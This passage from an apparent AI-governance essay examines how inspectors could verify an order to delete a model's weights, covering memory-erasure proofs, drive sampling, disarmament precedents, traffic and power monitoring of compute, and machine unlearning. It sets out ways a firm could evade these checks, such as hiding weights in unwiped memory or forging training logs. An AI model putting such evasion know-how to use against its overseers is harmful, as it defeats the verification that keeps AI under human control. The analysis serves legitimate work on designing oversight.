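The most damaging mistakes may therefore have no international remedy. A wrongly listed firm could lose its access to chips for years and be able to appeal only to the committee that listed it. State B could respond with its own unfriendly acts, which also need no proof.

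Reversible measures limit the compensation State A may have to pay. If it wrongly froze $500 million of the firm's money for a year, it would owe $30 million in interest at 6 percent, plus compensation for any sales the firm lost because it could not pay its suppliers. If State A had deleted the only copy of M2, it might have to pay for training the model again, and the firm's customers could have moved to M1 in the meantime.

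## Verifying that model weights have been deleted

An order to delete M2 does little for State A unless someone can check that the firm obeyed. When the firm reports that M2 is gone, it may mean that it erased a particular file, that it has no copy anywhere, or that it has given up the abilities it took from M1. Inspectors can check that a file was erased from a machine they can examine. They can collect evidence for the other two claims but cannot prove them.

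### Erasing a file from one machine

Deleting a file normally removes only the record of where the file is stored, and a technician can often recover the contents. Overwriting the file is safer, but inspectors who rely on the firm's own software to confirm the overwrite have to trust that software. A proof of secure erasure removes the need for that trust. The inspectors give the machine enough random data to fill its entire memory, then ask for randomly chosen pieces back. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that can return any piece has no room left for M2. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) similarly defines success as the device holding, at some moment, exactly the verifier's data, which must be as large as the device's whole writable memory.

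Suppose M2's 2 terabytes are on a server with 4 terabytes of storage. The inspectors have to send 4 terabytes, because the server could store 2 in the empty half and keep M2. Sending 4 terabytes at 10 gigabits per second takes about 53 minutes, but writing them to disk takes longer. In *Memory Wipes*, a post about experiments with AI servers, samdorey found that a 1-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took about 1 hour 35 minutes to fill. Four such drives would take the same time if the server filled them in parallel, and over six hours if it filled them one by one. The inspectors should start asking questions only when all four drives are full, or the firm could keep M2 by moving it from drive to drive.

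If the server had kept all of M2, half of the random data would be missing, and the server would have about a one in a million chance of answering 20 questions correctly. If a firm kept only 1 percent of M2, which would take up 20 gigabytes of the server's 4 terabytes, inspectors would need to ask about 920 questions for a 99 percent chance of detecting the retained data, based on the formula used earlier for spot checks of training records.

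A server could also cheat by getting the answers from another computer. Designers of these protocols used to require the device to be cut off from all communication. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, replaced this requirement with a time limit too short for a distant helper to meet. In a data centre, however, the helper may be in the next rack. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, estimates that a server reads its own memory in up to 0.2 microseconds and a neighbouring server's in one or two, and knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish the two. For a single deletion order, unplugging the network cables would be simpler.

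Inspectors wiping many servers can send each one a short seed, from which it computes the random data itself. This gives the server another way to cheat, since it could delete the data and recompute a piece when asked. To make this recomputation too slow, the method of Bursuc and colleagues makes each piece depend on a long chain of earlier calculations. In samdorey's tests, a processor could do about 40,900 of these calculations in the one millisecond allowed for an answer, so samdorey used a longer chain of 65,536. Scaling up from these tests, samdorey estimated that wiping a GB200 compute tray, a recent Nvidia server unit, would take 43 minutes without its drives and could take more than 24 hours with them.

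Some memory always goes unwiped because the wiping program has to run somewhere. samdorey expects it to need less than a gigabyte, and the firm would need roughly 1,900 such remnants to hide all of M2. Flash drives are a bigger worry because they contain spare capacity that the computer cannot address, and Cankaya lists what a cheat could do with it as an open question. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, also point out that these protocols are not designed to defeat forensic recovery. They tested the protocols on small connected devices with less than half a megabyte of memory. One protocol in their survey provably erases only 1/32 of a device's memory, which on the 4-terabyte server would leave almost enough room for two copies of M2.

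The inspectors should therefore shred the drives, which cost far less than AI chips, and use the erasure proof only for the working memory of servers the firm wants to keep using. Before shredding anything, they should check that the file matches the fingerprint the firm registered for M2. Otherwise, the destroyed file may not be M2.

### Why no test can rule out another copy

Copying M2 leaves the original unchanged, so the file contains no record of how many copies exist. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) contrasts physical, detectable computing hardware with data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the challenges for any AI agreement. Inspectors could show that the firm lied by finding one hidden drive with a copy of M2, but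 they cannot confirm the deletion however many empty drives they examine.

Random sampling works well inside one machine, but it does little to show that a firm has deleted M2 from all its drives. Suppose the firm declares 100,000 drives, and inspectors examine 1,000 at random without finding M2. By Cankaya's figures, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.3 percent of the drives contain it, which still allows for 300 copies. If only one drive contains M2, the inspectors have a 1 percent chance of picking it, and the firm would be unlikely to declare that drive at all.

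### Destruction with and without witnesses

Chemical weapons inspectors have watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, the last of them in Kentucky in July 2023. They stayed at the plants and could confirm what went in, but not that a government had declared everything. Libya declared a stock of mustard gas in 2004 and began to destroy it under inspection. After Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011, the new authorities declared mustard-filled shells that he had kept back.

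South Africa took apart its six nuclear bombs with no inspector present. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons only in March 1993, after his government had destroyed the designs. The International Atomic Energy Agency used the enrichment plant's records to calculate how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have produced, compared this with what South Africa still had, and found the figures consistent. South African officials also let inspectors visit the sites they asked to see and talk to former staff.

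That calculation worked because making a bomb uses up uranium, whereas the firm can make a hundred copies of M2 without using anything up. The nearest substitute is for inspectors to compare the drives the firm bought with those it still has or can show it discarded. Missing drives would justify questions, but anyone can buy a drive large enough to hold M2 without the purchase appearing in the firm's accounts. South Africa's choice of what to destroy is a more useful precedent. The firm should delete the weights but keep the records of who copied them, when and to where.

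Weapons destruction is hard to verify afterwards if a government does it in secret and keeps poor records. Iraq destroyed many banned weapons this way in the summer of 1991, without telling the UN inspectors. The inspectors could later dig up and count bomb fragments, but they could not do the same for the 8,500 litres of anthrax that Iraq said it had made and destroyed. Hans Blix, who led the inspections, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had no convincing evidence of the anthrax's destruction. The United States and its allies invaded in March. American investigators concluded the next year that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed its biological agents too.

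A firm that panics and deletes M2 on the day of the accusation could, like Iraq, be telling the truth but unable to prove it. State B should therefore order the firm to delete nothing until inspectors arrive. State A should not treat an unexplained gap as proof of a hidden copy. Cankaya cites the intelligence failure over Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical signs, and wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure for distinguishing malfunctions from cheating.

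### Insiders and large computing sites

Inspectors checking that a firm has deleted model weights could use insiders as sources. The firm's engineers could sign statements listing every copy they knew of, which would make a later lie easier to prove and punish, and inspectors could interview them separately about backups. The most useful source on Iraq's weapons was an insider. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run the weapons programmes, and after he defected in August 1995 Iraq handed over a large collection of documents and admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons.

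If 20 people know about a hidden copy and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will report it is 64 percent. With two people, it is about 10 percent. One engineer can keep M2 on a drive in a drawer, whereas Iraq needed many people to make and store its weapons.

Whoever hides M2 still needs chips to run it, and large groups of chips are easier to watch. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips through the supply chain than look for secret data centres, which may still be hard to find. At declared sites, inspectors could record the traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The devices would fingerprint all data going in or out, and an auditor could later choose a fingerprint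 and have the firm send the matching data to a sealed facility for checking. If M2 had been answering customers, its answers would be in that traffic. The proposal does not cover undeclared chips, a problem that an earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), puts "fully outside" its scope. It also would not detect copies that left before the devices were installed.

Electricity use provides a cruder check. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites an experiment in which Gargiulo and Kulp used the current drawn by a chip to distinguish training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for model families their classifier had not seen. This method could reveal that a site claiming only to serve customers is training a model, but not whether that model is a new version of M2. An operator could also undermine the check by training a model while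 inspectors record what normal work looks like.

Small sites could still escape monitoring, since the methods of Baker and colleagues are meant for much larger ones. If the firm compressed M2 to one byte per parameter, the model would fit on 16 H100 chips. So monitoring could stop the firm from selling M2 to millions of customers, but not from using it privately, for example to write training data for its next model.

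### Making a model forget

A firm that fine-tuned stolen weights has nothing to keep once M1 is gone, but one that distilled M1 might offer to keep M2 and remove the influence of M1's answers from it. Researchers call this machine unlearning, which aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the removed data.

Exact unlearning means retraining the model without the unwanted data. A developer can reduce the computation this takes by splitting its data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers, so that it has to retrain only one of them, but it must set this up before training. Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights of the existing model, for example by subtracting the changes that the unwanted data made. This takes much less computation, but the rest of the training built on those changes, so some of their influence remains.

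The finished weights cannot settle whether a model has unlearned anything. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that different data can produce the same weights. In each step of training, the developer takes a small batch of b examples and moves the weights by their average effect:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η (g₁ + … + g_b) / b.

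Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, which measures how the model's error on that example depends on the weights, and η sets the step size. Suppose two of M1's answers have gradients of 3 and −1 for one weight, which average to 1. Two examples from an innocent source with gradients of 2 and 0 have the same average, so they move that weight by the same amount.

Thudi and colleagues looked for such substitutes by drawing random batches and keeping the one whose effect on the weights was closest to the original's. The match must hold for all of the weights at once, but it need not be exact, because an examiner who repeats a training step on different chips must allow for small rounding differences. This worked on standard models and datasets. A firm could therefore rewrite M2's training log so that M1's answers never appear, and hand over the log with an unchanged M2. Thudi and colleagues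 concluded that an auditor can check only whether the developer carried out a suitable unlearning procedure. No published forgery appears to involve a model as large as M2.

Work from 2025 narrows the problem without removing it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, still lists swapped data as a way to pass a check of training logs. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) calculates how rare suitable substitutes are. Their share of all possible data is at most about

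ε^((d − r)/2),

where ε is the mismatch the examiner tolerates, d is the number of dimensions of the data, and r is the number of directions in which the data can change with little effect on the gradient. If ε is 0.01 and d − r is 20, the share is 10⁻²⁰. A close match is therefore very unlikely to turn up by chance, but the result does not cover data that somebody has engineered to match, and a firm under a deletion order has a reason to engineer it.

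*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes that the developer prove cryptographically that it followed the procedure, and includes defences against two known ways of finding substitutes. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) warns that for large models such proofs are big and slow, and that the protected areas of most current chips have too little memory to be an alternative. It may be more practical to require the firm to send the treaty organization a fingerprint of every batch before training on it, so that it could not swap the batch afterwards. Inspectors could impose this on any retraining that follows the order, but it would come too late for the original M2.

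Another approach is to test what the model does. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also notes that an auditor generally has no retrained model to compare against, and proposes a statistical test of whether the model's outputs are independent of what it was supposed to forget. This test is better suited to a request to forget one person's records than to M2. State A complains that M2 learned to write good code from millions of answers. That skill does not depend on any one of them.

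A model can also fail a test of knowledge it still has. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took models that had been trained to forget a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models then recovered 88 percent of the accuracy they had before unlearning on the remaining facts, which could not be inferred from the ones used in retraining. If M2 does badly on a coding test after unlearning, inspectors should retrain it briefly and test it again.

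### What the firm could rebuild

Deleting M2 achieves little if the firm keeps M1's answers. At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges come to about 128 gigabytes of text, which fits on a memory card. The firm could use the answers to train M2 again for about $6 million, the training cost used earlier. The order should cover the answers and anything the firm made from them, including translations and paraphrases that a search against M1's logs would miss.

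M2 may also have descendants. Comparing weights would again miss any that trained only on M2's answers, and examiners need a model to compare with a suspected descendant, M3. If M2 was built from stolen weights, they can use State A's M1, which M3 should also resemble. If M2 was distilled, they need M2 itself, so a neutral facility would have to keep one sealed copy until the monitoring ends. State A may dislike this, but without the copy a renamed M2 would be much harder to recognise.

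### A sample deletion order

Suppose a tribunal with the necessary authority finds that the firm fine-tuned stolen weights to make M2 and kept a collection of M1's answers. State B agrees to admit a treaty organization's inspectors, who come from neither state. The order could read as follows.

| What the firm must do | Who watches, and for how long | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing yet, and list every copy of M1, M2 and M1's answers, including backups and customers' copies | The organization receives the list within 10 days | That the list is complete |
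| Hand over the drives for shredding, after a fingerprint check | Inspectors on site, one week | That no other drive holds a copy |
| Fill the memory of the servers that ran M2 with random data, with the network cables unplugged | The same inspectors, during the same week | What is in the last gigabyte or so of each server |
| Delete M1's answers and all text made from them | Examiners with M1's logs, 30 days | That no paraphrases remain |
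| List all models made from M2, delete those that contain its weights, and submit new models for comparison with M1 | A sealed neutral facility, three years | That no later model learned from M2's answers |
| Accept traffic and power monitoring at large computing sites | The organization, three years | What happens at small or undeclared sites |
| Keep copying and training records, and let staff speak to inspectors in private | The organization, five years | What silent employees know |

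The three-year limit is a guess at how long M2 would be worth hiding. A model that could help build a biological weapon would justify a longer limit, because it would stay dangerous even after better models replaced it.

The inspectors should certify only that they saw the firm erase the listed files on a certain date and found no other copy before the monitoring ended. If they certified that M2 no longer existed, a copy found later on a single drive would prove them wrong. State A would also find it harder to reopen the case, because State B could point to the certificate.
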